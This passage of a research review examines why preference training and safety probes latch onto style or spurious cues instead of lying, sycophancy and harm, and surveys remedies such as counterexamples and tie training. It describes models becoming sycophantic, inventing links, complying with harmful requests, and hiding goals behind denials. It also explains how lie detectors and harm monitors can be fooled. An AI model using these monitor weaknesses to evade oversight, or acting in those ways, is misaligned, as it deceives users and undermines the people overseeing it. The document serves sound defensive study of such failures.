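Preference training is a harder case because DPO works somewhat like a classifier and might teach a model little besides style. How much else it teaches depends partly on what the preference data reward.

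*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven widely used preference datasets. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other for each pair of replies, and used a sparse autoencoder to find up to 32 recurring kinds of difference in each dataset. A language model described each kind in words. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred, allowing for length.

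LMArena is a site where users compare chatbots. In its data, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. When one reply correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred refusals of harmful requests, but expressing uncertainty lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 points. A model trained on those preferences could learn to sound sure of things it does not know.

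A reward model trained on the LMArena data learned to prefer harmful replies so strongly that it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the most affected pairs, it scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test. Compliance with harmful requests therefore had a strong influence on the model, even though the data also rewarded formatting.

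The analysis is less informative about lying because Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the embeddings they used are unlikely to represent correctness. If a reply's truth barely changes its embedding, a method that looks for differences between good and bad replies will have the same difficulty detecting falsehood as a classifier.

### Whether preference training mostly learns style

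*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) is the most direct attempt to separate style from substance inside a model during preference training. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues kept two Gemma 2 chat models unchanged and trained a small adapter that could only raise or lower their internal features at one layer. The training used UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and SimPO, a method similar to DPO. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. One group covered presentation, such as formatting and punctuation, and another covered ethics, safety and honesty.

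The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the training loss, which is higher when the adapter fits the preferences less well.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style: share of active internal features before training | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Style: relative change in that share | +155% | +256% |
| Ethics, safety, honesty: share before training | 22.8% | 19.2% |
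| Ethics, safety, honesty: relative change | −44% | −54% |
| Loss with all the adapter's changes | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without its changes to ethics, safety, honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |

The losses are good evidence that the adapter relied mainly on style. In the smaller model, switching off the adapter's changes to ethics, safety and honesty made almost no difference to the loss.

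Much of the fall in the share of honesty-related features reflects the growth of style features. In the smaller model, style grew from 19% to about 50% of the active features, so the share of non-style features had to fall by an average of 37%. The share of ethics, safety and honesty features fell by 44%, only a little more. In the larger model, the share of non-style features fell by an average of 34% and that of the ethics, safety and honesty group by 54%, so the growth of style explains less of the fall.

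The models also did not become less truthful by the one measure Ferrao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The smaller model's score rose from 55.8 to 56.1 and the larger one's from 61.0 to 62.1. When the researchers trained new adapters that could not use style features, the scores rose to 60.1 and 62.8. This suggests that style had displaced something more useful, at least in the smaller model.

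But training these adapters is a poor stand-in for normal preference training. The larger model's replies beat a reference model's in 35% of comparisons before training and 0.2% afterwards, and its score on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. The official version of the same model with full SimPO training scored 78% on the same problems. An adapter that can only turn internal features up or down may exaggerate how much preference training depends on style.

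### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues trained whole models to test whether the data could predict the results. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3. They grouped related internal features into clusters and measured how much more often each cluster was active in preferred replies than in rejected ones. They then compared the model's replies before and after training. The differences in the data predicted 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9).

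They also predicted changes that would occur only with certain prompts. Let u be the difference between the preferred and the rejected reply along some cluster, and let S be the set of pairs whose prompts share a subject, such as physics. The predicted effect is

Δ = (average u inside S) − (average u outside S).

Subtracting the second average removes whatever the whole dataset rewards, such as longer replies, and the R² was then only 0.58. Many of these groups contain about 0.1% of the data, too little to change a model's behaviour reliably. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they do not show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

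The method revealed several behaviours that nobody had meant to teach. In one group of pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request, often because the request was framed as fiction. DPO made models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse fewer harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo and Dolci, calls this a safety regression in its own account of the work. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them more compliant in general, rather than malicious like the models trained on insecure code.

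After DPO, the model also gave more web links when asked about sensitive subjects, and it invented almost all of them. Goodfire interprets this as the model learning what help looks like without learning to help. Inventing links is also a form of dishonesty, and here it comes directly from a feature of presentation.

For sycophancy, the method predicted the praise for nonsensical physics questions described earlier. Bhalla and colleagues found hardly any other clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci. On general tests of sycophancy, the model already scored high after supervised fine-tuning and changed little during DPO, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. The small changes during DPO are therefore poor evidence that sycophancy is hard to instil, because the model was already sycophantic and the data contained little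 that would make it more so.

More deliberate training can raise sycophancy further. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that using DPO to strengthen one value at a time in OLMo, Llama and Mistral models made them more validating and sycophantic, whichever value was chosen. As with warmth, the sycophancy was a side effect of training for something else.

### How OLMo 3's values changed

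*Where do LLM values come from* (July 2026) tracked the values of OLMo 3 7B through every stage of training. It used 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them. The questions covered 265 values, such as luxury and responsiveness to trauma. A language model judged how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers combined these judgements into a ranking of the values.

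Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included examples designed to teach safe behaviour, but fell during DPO. After DPO, for example, the model began to validate the delusions of a user who showed signs of psychosis. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

Much of this pattern may reflect how often the model refuses. For many safety-related values, the answer that favours the value most is a refusal, so a model that refuses less will give answers that show less support for all of them. When the researchers wrote new questions that did not call for refusals, the safety-related values still tended to change together, though less closely. OLMo 3's values therefore seem to depend partly on a general tendency towards caution, which training can strengthen or weaken.

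The training data predict some of these changes. For each DPO pair, the researchers measured how far the difference between the two replies' activations pointed in the direction of each value. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels on the same model, reports that this measure predicted the order of the changes with a rank correlation of 0.741. The longer study applied several such methods to more models and calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Its predictions were only sometimes better than an explanation based on refusal alone, and the researchers suspect that their approximations were too simple.

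A 1% sample of the data gave similar predictions, so the push towards certain values must come in small amounts from examples throughout the dataset. The choice of data can also matter more than the amount. Fine-tuning OLMo on the safer half of a set of real conversations made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole set.

*Value Drifts* (2025), by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that standard preference training hardly alters them, because the two replies in a pair usually express similar values. Dolci may be an exception. Its pairs include refusals set against harmful compliance, and many match a large model's reply with a very small model's, which may differ more in their values. If so, the results are compatible, and how far preference training can change a model's values depends on the contrast within the pairs.

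### How a weak cue can become a strong habit

In the contests behind the ranking, either feature alone predicts every label, so a classifier that learns one has little to gain from learning the other. Labels in real preference data are much harder to predict. Movva and colleagues' best reward models averaged a score of only 0.766 at predicting which of two replies a person had preferred, where guessing scores 0.5. Even a model that learns the style in such data well still makes many errors, and learning other features can reduce them.

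A slight tendency can then add up. Suppose that the more sycophantic reply is the preferred one in 51% of 260,000 pairs. A classifier that always picked the more sycophantic reply would be right only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the sycophantic reply is preferred 5,200 more times than it is rejected, about ten times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If each pair pushes the model slightly towards the preferred reply, the pushes in other directions largely cancel out and the push towards sycophancy remains. Whether it noticeably changes the model's behaviour depends on how large each push is.

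Supervised fine-tuning does not need a contrast between replies. The models in the emergent misalignment experiments learned both the format of the training replies and the character that those replies suggested. A model can therefore learn lying or sycophancy from the replies it imitates, even if these traits ranked low in the contests.

This account predicts that sycophancy should be hardest to instil with DPO when some style feature distinguishes every preferred reply from every rejected one, because the model can then satisfy the preferences through style alone. Adding pairs in which only the rejected reply has that feature should make the model more sycophantic, even if the number of sycophantic replies stays the same. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions.

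## What weak cues mean for safety monitors

A safety monitor is a classifier that flags lies, sycophancy or harmful requests while a model is in use. The low rank of the safety features suggests that such a monitor may learn to detect something else. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train monitors on labelled examples.
2. In those examples, the safety feature occurs together with some other feature, its partner, and nobody notices.
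3. A classifier that can learn either feature usually learns the partner.
4. The monitor therefore detects the partner. It misses the safety feature when the partner is absent, and raises false alarms when the partner appears alone.

Measurements support only part of this conclusion. The ranking shows that models usually learn lying and sycophancy less readily than the partner feature correlated with them in the data. Nobody has measured how often the data behind real monitors contain an unnoticed correlation, although several published lie-detection datasets do contain one. The conclusion also depends on where developers use the monitor, because a monitor that detects the partner will still flag the right texts if the partner accompanies the safety feature there too.

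In the contests behind the ranking, the two features always occurred together, which is rare in real data. When there are exceptions, a classifier that follows the partner feature gets them wrong in training and can correct those errors only by using something else. The ranking is therefore close to the worst case for a monitor, but a correlation with some exceptions may be enough to mislead one.

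### Lie detectors and instructions to lie

Models seldom lie spontaneously in tests, so researchers often collect lies by telling a model to deceive. In such data, whether the model was told to deceive predicts the labels almost as well as whether it is lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares a detector's performance on instructed and spontaneous deception. In the test data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive replies came without an instruction to deceive. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 122 of 2,928 did.

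The detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random deceptive reply above a random truthful one, so guessing scores 0.5. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception. A detector that responded only to the instruction to deceive would produce much the same pattern, since neither spontaneous lies nor truthful replies involve one. But spontaneous deception may also be harder to detect for other reasons, for instance because the activations contain less information that the reply is false.

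In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether two published deception probes respond to text that looks deceptive but deceives nobody. Both probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on Instructed-Pairs, a dataset that tells the model to complete a fact honestly or deceptively. Training used only the words before the true or false ending, so the honest and deceptive examples differed mainly in the instruction. The other was trained on Roleplaying, in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie.

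The table gives the percentage of honest texts that the probes flagged as deceptive.

| What the model was doing | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a character's lie as an actor | 87–100% for both probes |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 96% for the Roleplaying probe, 4% for the Instructed-Pairs probe |
| Answering as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% for both probes |

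In one recital, the model plays a student and repeats a line about a grandmother's urgent surgery. The line is false within the scene, but the model is only rehearsing it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or the general subject of deception, rather than to an intention to deceive. They limit this conclusion to the probes and model they tested.

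Their examples suggest why some of the rates were low. A recital contains only the lie, while the paraphrases and translations also contain the model's own comments. The probes' scores are averages over the whole reply, so these comments dilute the lie's effect on the score. The alien's sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant's says that the human eye can see evil spirits. If these examples are typical, the alien may have triggered few false alarms because it said few false things.

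von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They point out that the training data for several of these probes have system prompts that predict the label, sometimes because the prompt is the only difference between an honest example and a deceptive one. They then built three test sets, each of which separates truth from something that often accompanies it:

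- **Likelihood.** Honest answers are usually the ones a model is most likely to give. Here, the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **The character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
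- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows this instruction and the right answer, "(13)", breaks it.

All eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. A new linear probe passed all of them after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction. The activations therefore contained usable information about truth that the earlier probes had not learned to rely on.

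The two teams disagree about role-play. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's false claims honest because the character is not trying to mislead anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count a conspiracy theorist's false claims as lies because they contradict what the model says in its normal role, and because the user reads the same falsehood either way. A probe that flagged both characters would fail the first team's test and pass the second's. Before developers can count a monitor's false positives, they therefore need to decide whether it should detect false statements or attempts to deceive.

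### Why a high score can mislead

A monitor that relies on a feature that accompanies the target behavior, such as the validation-seeking users in the earlier example, can score perfectly on test examples from the same collection as its training data.

A high probe score can mean little, as experiments on the open model OLMo 3 7B show. Researchers took harmful requests in seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, from the BeaverTails dataset, and harmless requests from Alpaca. At 39 checkpoints in the model's training, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones and used the difference as a probe. The probe's AUC was about 0.9 or higher even at the first checkpoint, when the network was still untrained.

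An untrained network assigns a different random vector to each token, even though it has learned nothing about harm. If some words are more common in harmful requests, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests will differ, and a probe can use that difference to tell them apart. Such a probe works much like a classifier that counts words.

The researchers had a language model reword the test requests to avoid the training set's vocabulary. The probe's AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints but was high again by the end of training, so the finished model represents something about harm beyond particular words. The original test could not show this change because the probe scored close to the maximum throughout training.

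Sentence structure can also reveal which requests are harmful. In one test, the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the same structure, and the untrained network scored close to chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When they used harmless versions with different phrasing, high scores reappeared early in training. A test set that removes one shortcut can therefore introduce another.

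By contrast, a similar probe for true and false statements started with a much lower AUC and improved gradually. The researchers suspect that this is due more to differences between the datasets than to differences between truth and harm.

Monitors that score well on data similar to their training data can fail badly on other data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports the accuracy of probes on Gemma-3-4b-it, each trained on a different dataset to detect harmful requests.

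| Training collection | Same collection | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |

The second probe classified more than 90% of the harmful requests in HarmBench as harmless. Random guessing would have caught half of them. The better results on Dolly are weak evidence that the probe works, because a probe that labels almost everything unfamiliar as harmless will do well on a harmless dataset.

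### Features that a probe can read but does not learn

A model's activations can clearly indicate whether its reply is sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then challenged their answers, for example by asking "are you sure?" They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A linear probe on Gemma's layer 15 activations distinguished sycophantic replies from other replies with 99.6% accuracy.

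The team also trained probes on individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, were highly informative. Adjusting the output of such heads cut the rate of sycophantic switches from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, so these heads also influence the behaviour. Adjusting the layer's overall activations had a smaller effect in Llama and none in Gemma, even though the probe there was almost perfect.

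High accuracy on this dataset could come partly from the probe detecting apologies rather than sycophancy. Every conversation contains pushback from the user, so pushback alone cannot distinguish sycophantic replies from the others. But in the published examples, sycophantic replies open with an apology and phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!", and these are among the words that the informative heads attend to most. In one reply that Genadi and colleagues print, Gemma apologised in just these words after they adjusted the heads, then repeated its correct answer. That reply would make a good test case, but they do not report how the probe scores such replies.

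Agreement is also likely to accompany sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with users who held opposite views on the same topic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the opposite view about as often, so its agreement on this topic was not sycophantic. On other topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, it agreed with whichever view the user expressed, averaging 93% agreement across those topics.

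Buchan then found the direction that separates the model's activations before it agrees from those before it disagrees, and shifted the activations along it towards disagreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, and agreement with correct statements fell by 14%. The direction overlapped about equally with the activations for sycophantic and for factual agreement, so a monitor that used it would detect agreement whether or not the user was right.

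The activations for the two kinds of agreement nevertheless differed. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their similarity was 0.153, compared with 0.317 when Buchan split the examples at random. Some of that difference may come from the topics, since most of the sycophantic examples are about taste and the factual ones are about science and history.

A feature is readable if some set of probe weights can separate texts that have it from texts that lack it. Training has to find those weights, and correlated data give it little reason to. In the earlier invented example of a probe trained on Spanish lies and accurate English, being in Spanish added (4, 1) to the activations and lying added (1, 2). The trained weights were (5, 3), which misclassified both conflict cells. Weights of (−1, 4) would have classified all four cells correctly:

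| Text | Position | Score with (5, 3) | Score with (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lie (training) | (2.5, 1.5) | 17 | 3.5 |
| Accurate English (training) | (−2.5, −1.5) | −17 | −3.5 |
| Accurate Spanish (conflict cell) | (1.5, −0.5) | 6 | −3.5 |
| English lie (conflict cell) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −6 | 3.5 |

With the second set of weights, the language makes no difference, because (−1 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 0. Lying is therefore perfectly readable in these activations. But both sets of weights sort the training texts correctly, and (5, 3) leaves a wider gap between the classes. Dividing the difference in score by the length of the weight vector gives

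34/√34 ≈ 5.8 for (5, 3) and 7/√17 ≈ 1.7 for (−1, 4).

A penalty on large weights favors the wider gap, so the probe learns to detect the language. If the training data also contained correctly labeled examples of accurate statements in Spanish and lies in English, (5, 3) would make errors and the probe would have to move towards (−1, 4).

### Probes that do better under misleading conditions

Some probes do remain accurate when the wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict what a request would require of a model: outside information, processing such as a calculation, or a change to the world such as a booking. These are not safety features, but the test is relevant because it includes 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong requirement. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question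 is how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

| Share of requests with all three properties correct | Ordinary requests | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Classifiers that use only the text | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

The probes' lead grew from about 10 percentage points to more than 20, so they had learned more than the surface wording. They still got about 40% of the misleading requests wrong. The probes also had an advantage over the classifiers in the ranking, because the probes' training data contained all eight combinations of the three properties in equal numbers.

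Another approach is to limit a probe's inputs. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions in the role of different characters, including a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and averaged the activations for each character. They then found the three directions along which the characters differed most. A text's positions along these directions are its "persona coordinates", and the probe's only inputs are these three numbers instead of the full activations. A spurious feature that does not move a text along any of the three directions cannot affect the probe.

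The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets, five about deception and five about sycophancy, and tested them on the others. Persona coordinates improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, and the pattern was broadly similar in an 8-billion-parameter model. Some probes became worse at classifying texts from their own dataset, which is consistent with losing a useful shortcut, though they may also have lost genuine information. The test sets were small, with 22 to 201 examples each.

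The sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and persona coordinates only narrowed the gap. A developer who tests a sycophancy monitor on a second dataset could therefore get a reassuring result just because both datasets belong to the same group.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a monitor can learn to detect falsehood. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of true and false final replies, and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added examples from elsewhere so that a probe could not rely on the text's origin to tell true replies from false ones.

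About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a short reply. Whether the reply is true depends on the earlier answer:

| Earlier answer | Final reply "Yes" | Final reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | true | false |
| Deceptive | false | true |

Neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label by itself, so a probe has to use the relation between them.

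Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested a probe on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which denial was the lie. The probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

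This probe was a small nonlinear neural network that read several layers and many tokens at once, so its success does not contradict the finding that lying ranked low for linear probes on averaged activations. It had both a more powerful architecture and better data, and this result alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Scoring a monitor on conflict cells

A developer can check whether a monitor responds to a suspected partner feature by testing it on all four combinations of that feature and the one it is meant to detect. The table shows invented results for two sycophancy monitors. In the training data for both, every sycophantic example involved a user seeking validation.

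| Test texts | Should the monitor flag them? | Monitor A flags | Monitor B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic reply, user seeks validation | yes | 96% | 96% |
| Honest reply, neutral user | no | 3% | 3% |
| Sycophantic reply, neutral user (conflict cell) | yes | 20% | 88% |
| Honest reply, user seeks validation (conflict cell) | no | 75% | 9% |

Monitors A and B are each right 96.5% of the time on a test set that resembles the training data. On the conflict cells, A is right 22.5% of the time and B 89.5%.

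The four rates also show how much each feature matters. Comparing sycophantic with honest replies while holding the type of user constant gives the effect of sycophancy on monitor A:

½[(96 − 75) + (20 − 3)] = 19 percentage points.

Comparing the two types of user while holding the type of reply constant gives the effect of validation-seeking:

½[(96 − 20) + (75 − 3)] = 74 percentage points.

For B, the effects are 86 and 7 points. Subtracting the partner's effect from the safety feature's effect always gives the difference between the two conflict cells, which is 20 − 75 = −55 for A and 88 − 9 = 79 for B. A negative result means that the monitor relies more on the partner than on the safety feature.

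How much harm this does depends on how often the two features separate in use. If a proportion q of sycophantic replies go to users who seek validation, monitor A catches

96q + 20(1 − q) per cent of them.

That is 88% if q is 0.9 and 58% if q is 0.5. Monitor A would also flag three quarters of the honest replies to validation-seeking users, which could mean many false alarms if such users are common.

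Natural examples of the conflict cells may be scarce, but developers can make them by editing existing exchanges. Removing the request for reassurance from a sycophantic exchange produces an example for one cell, and adding such a request to an honest exchange produces an example for the other. Someone should then check that each reply still deserves its label and that the editing has not introduced artifacts. With 200 texts per cell, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell A from B.

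The test covers only the partners that a developer thinks to check. Training a simple word-counting classifier on the monitor's data can suggest more candidates. If words such as "sorry" or "absolutely" separate the two classes well, the developer can next build conflict cells of honest replies that contain those words and sycophantic replies that don't.

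## How to make training follow the intended feature

Developers can add texts from the conflict cells to the training data as well as the test set, so that the model can learn which of two features matters. This is the most direct remedy for a spurious correlation, but developers have to know the partner feature and find texts in which only one of the two features is present. Other remedies require developers to know different things.

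| Remedy | What changes | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Some training texts have only one of the two features | The partner feature |
| Style-matched refusals | Refusals join the data, in the same style as the rest | The styles in the data |
| Tie training | Pairs of equally good replies join the preference data | Which replies are equally good |
| Naming the intended feature | The prompt states what to classify | The intended feature |
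| Inoculation prompting | The training prompt asks for an unwanted trait | The unwanted trait |
| Concept ablation | The model trains with part of its activations removed | Where the activations represent the unwanted concept |
| Relabelling pairs | Some preferred and rejected replies change places | A fault the model already has, and the pairs that cause it |

### Counterexamples

In the August 2026 ranking, texts from both conflict cells were added to the training data and labelled by the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuned classifiers, the result depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the data. A developer with a very large dataset may therefore need no more counterexamples than a developer with a small one.

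A likely reason is that a classifier learns from its errors. A classifier that follows the partner feature with 8 nats of confidence has almost no error on ordinary training texts. On a counterexample, it is wrong with the same confidence and its error is close to 1, so one counterexample changes the classifier about as much as 3,000 ordinary texts. Adding more ordinary texts hardly reduces that effect.

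Sometimes only one conflict cell is easy to fill. Accurate Spanish text is plentiful, while realistic English lies may be scarce. The researchers tested this case on all 663 pairs of features. They trained on three cells, with the added cell labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth. The added cell moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and in 69% of cases the classifier got the fourth cell right. Classifiers failed systematically when the partner feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one. Most of these failures involved safety features such as lying. When the partner was leetspeak, the added cell made almost no difference.

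Three cells are not always enough because they still fit more than one rule. In the earlier invented example, a probe had to separate Spanish lies (X) from accurate English (Y). Suppose the developer adds an equal number of accurate Spanish texts, labelled Y. The centre of the two Y cells is now (−0.5, −1). Subtracting it from the centre of the Spanish lies, (2.5, 1.5), gives weights of (3, 2.5). The scores below take the midpoint between the two centres as zero.

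| Text | Score | Probe's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lie (training) | 7.6 | X | X |
| Accurate English (training) | −14.9 | Y | Y |
| Accurate Spanish (training) | −0.4 | Y | Y |
| English lie (left out) | −6.9 | Y | X |

The probe has learned to answer X only when a text is both Spanish and false. That rule fits all the training data but misses every false English text. The same kind of gap in training data led Tülu 3 to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. When a safety feature occurs alongside a feature that the model learns easily, a developer should therefore plan to include training examples of each feature without the other.

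### Refusals in the style of the training data

Fine-tuning on harmless requests in a single style makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests in that style. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues developed SafeStyle, which adds harmful requests in the same style, paired with safe replies, to the training data. It adds 50 such examples to 10,000 ordinary ones, about 0.5% of the data.

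The table shows how fine-tuning changed compliance with harmful requests in the training style, in percentage points.

| Model and training style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
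| Llama-3.1-8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal documents | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

The models did not achieve this by refusing everything in the style. Their answers to harmless requests for poems and legal documents improved about as much as without the safety examples, though Qwen gained only about half as much in Shakespearean English.

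Matching the style matters less when the training data are already varied. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of instructions written by people, made Llama 41.6 points more compliant when no safety examples were included. With safety examples in varied styles, compliance was 3.7 points lower than the original model's, and with matched ones it was 4.5 points lower. To match the styles in such data, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the style wording from the requests, sampled ten common two-word phrases from it and had GPT-4o work them into the 50 safety examples. A developer can therefore match the styles without listing them by hand.

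Such a small number of examples is probably enough because these chat models could already refuse. The examples preserve a link between harm and refusal that fine-tuning would otherwise weaken. Teaching a classifier to recognise lies from scratch is harder, and 50 examples may not be enough.

### Ties in preference data

Developers can add another kind of counterexample to preference data by including ties, which are pairs of replies that are equal in quality but differ in style. They mark one reply in each pair as better at random. If the replies differ in formality, for example, they mark the more formal one as better half the time, so formality stops predicting the label.

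Let m be the margin by which the model's implicit reward favours the first reply over the second. On an ordinary pair, both quality and style contribute to m. On a tie, quality contributes nothing, so m depends on style alone. Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss is

L(m) = ½[ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ln(1 + eᵐ)].

The loss is smallest at m = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at m = 3. The model can reduce it only by giving less weight to the style features that separate the two replies, and this training stops changing those weights once the model is indifferent to the features. Training on pairs where the better reply always has the less favoured style doesn't stop at indifference, and too many of these pairs could make the model averse to the style it once favoured.

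*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about a simplified model that scores each reply as a weighted sum of fixed features and changes only a little in training. First, DPO generally gives weight to a spurious feature if preferred replies have more of it on average, or if differences in the feature go along with differences in quality. Even unlimited data of the same kind does not prevent this. Second, under a further stability condition, adding ties to the training data reduces the weight on spurious features.

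In this simplified model, the exception is a style feature that doesn't help predict the preferred reply once quality is taken into account. Such a feature gets no weight. This condition is hard to meet when the quality in question is truthfulness, because a model that detects falsehoods unreliably can usually improve its predictions by also using a style that tends to accompany them.

Moya and colleagues also calculated how much ties help when the spurious features vary equally in all directions. If a share α of the data are ordinary pairs, the weight on spurious features falls to at most

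αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size, where λ measures how much the features vary within ordinary pairs and σ² how much they vary within ties. With a quarter of the data as ties and equal variation, the fraction is 0.75. If the ties vary five times as much, it is 0.375. Ties with a large contrast in style are therefore worth more.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size almost always pointed to the same choice. With ordinary DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the irrelevant details pointed to it, 74% when they were uninformative and 64% when they pointed to the worse hotel. Adding ties between hotels whose irrelevant details differed greatly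 changed these figures to 92%, 83% and 87%. Ties with smaller differences raised the 64% figure only to 77%.

An experiment with a small neural network suggests that the gain from adding ties does not come from having more data. When the spurious features pointed to the wrong answer, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. Accuracy reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

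*Selective Tie Learning* reduces the number of ties used in training. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, so the method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then measures its margin on each candidate tie and keeps the ties with the largest margins. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% on a similar hotel task, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random.

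The same paper has the only test of ties that involves a safety feature. The safe reply was the better one in every pair, and it usually contained more copies of a certain emoji than the other reply in training but fewer in the test. The model preferred the safe reply 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. Ties helped here too, but the model was still far less reliable than on the hotel task. The tasks differ in too many ways to show that safety itself is the reason, though the result is consistent with safety's low rank.

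Ties can reduce reliance on features that the developer has never thought of, as long as those features differ between the tied replies. The developer must still judge correctly that the replies are equally good, a limit identified in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If the best available judgement is how good a reply looks after careful study, ties can stop a model from relying on how good it looks at a glance, but they cannot train it to prefer replies that are better in ways careful study misses. If a judge overlooks a subtle lie and calls the two replies equal, the tie trains the model to be indifferent to that lie.

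A developer could apply the method to sycophancy by pairing a warm correction of a user's mistake with a blunt one that contains the same facts. So far, both teams have tested ties only in settings they built or partly controlled, and creating good ties at scale is still an open problem.

A simpler precaution is to collect replies from many models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a theoretical argument that spurious features are more likely to emerge when the preference data comes from a few pairs of models than from a larger, more varied pool. Using many models doesn't require knowing what the spurious features are, but it cannot remove a habit that all the models share.

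### Naming the intended feature

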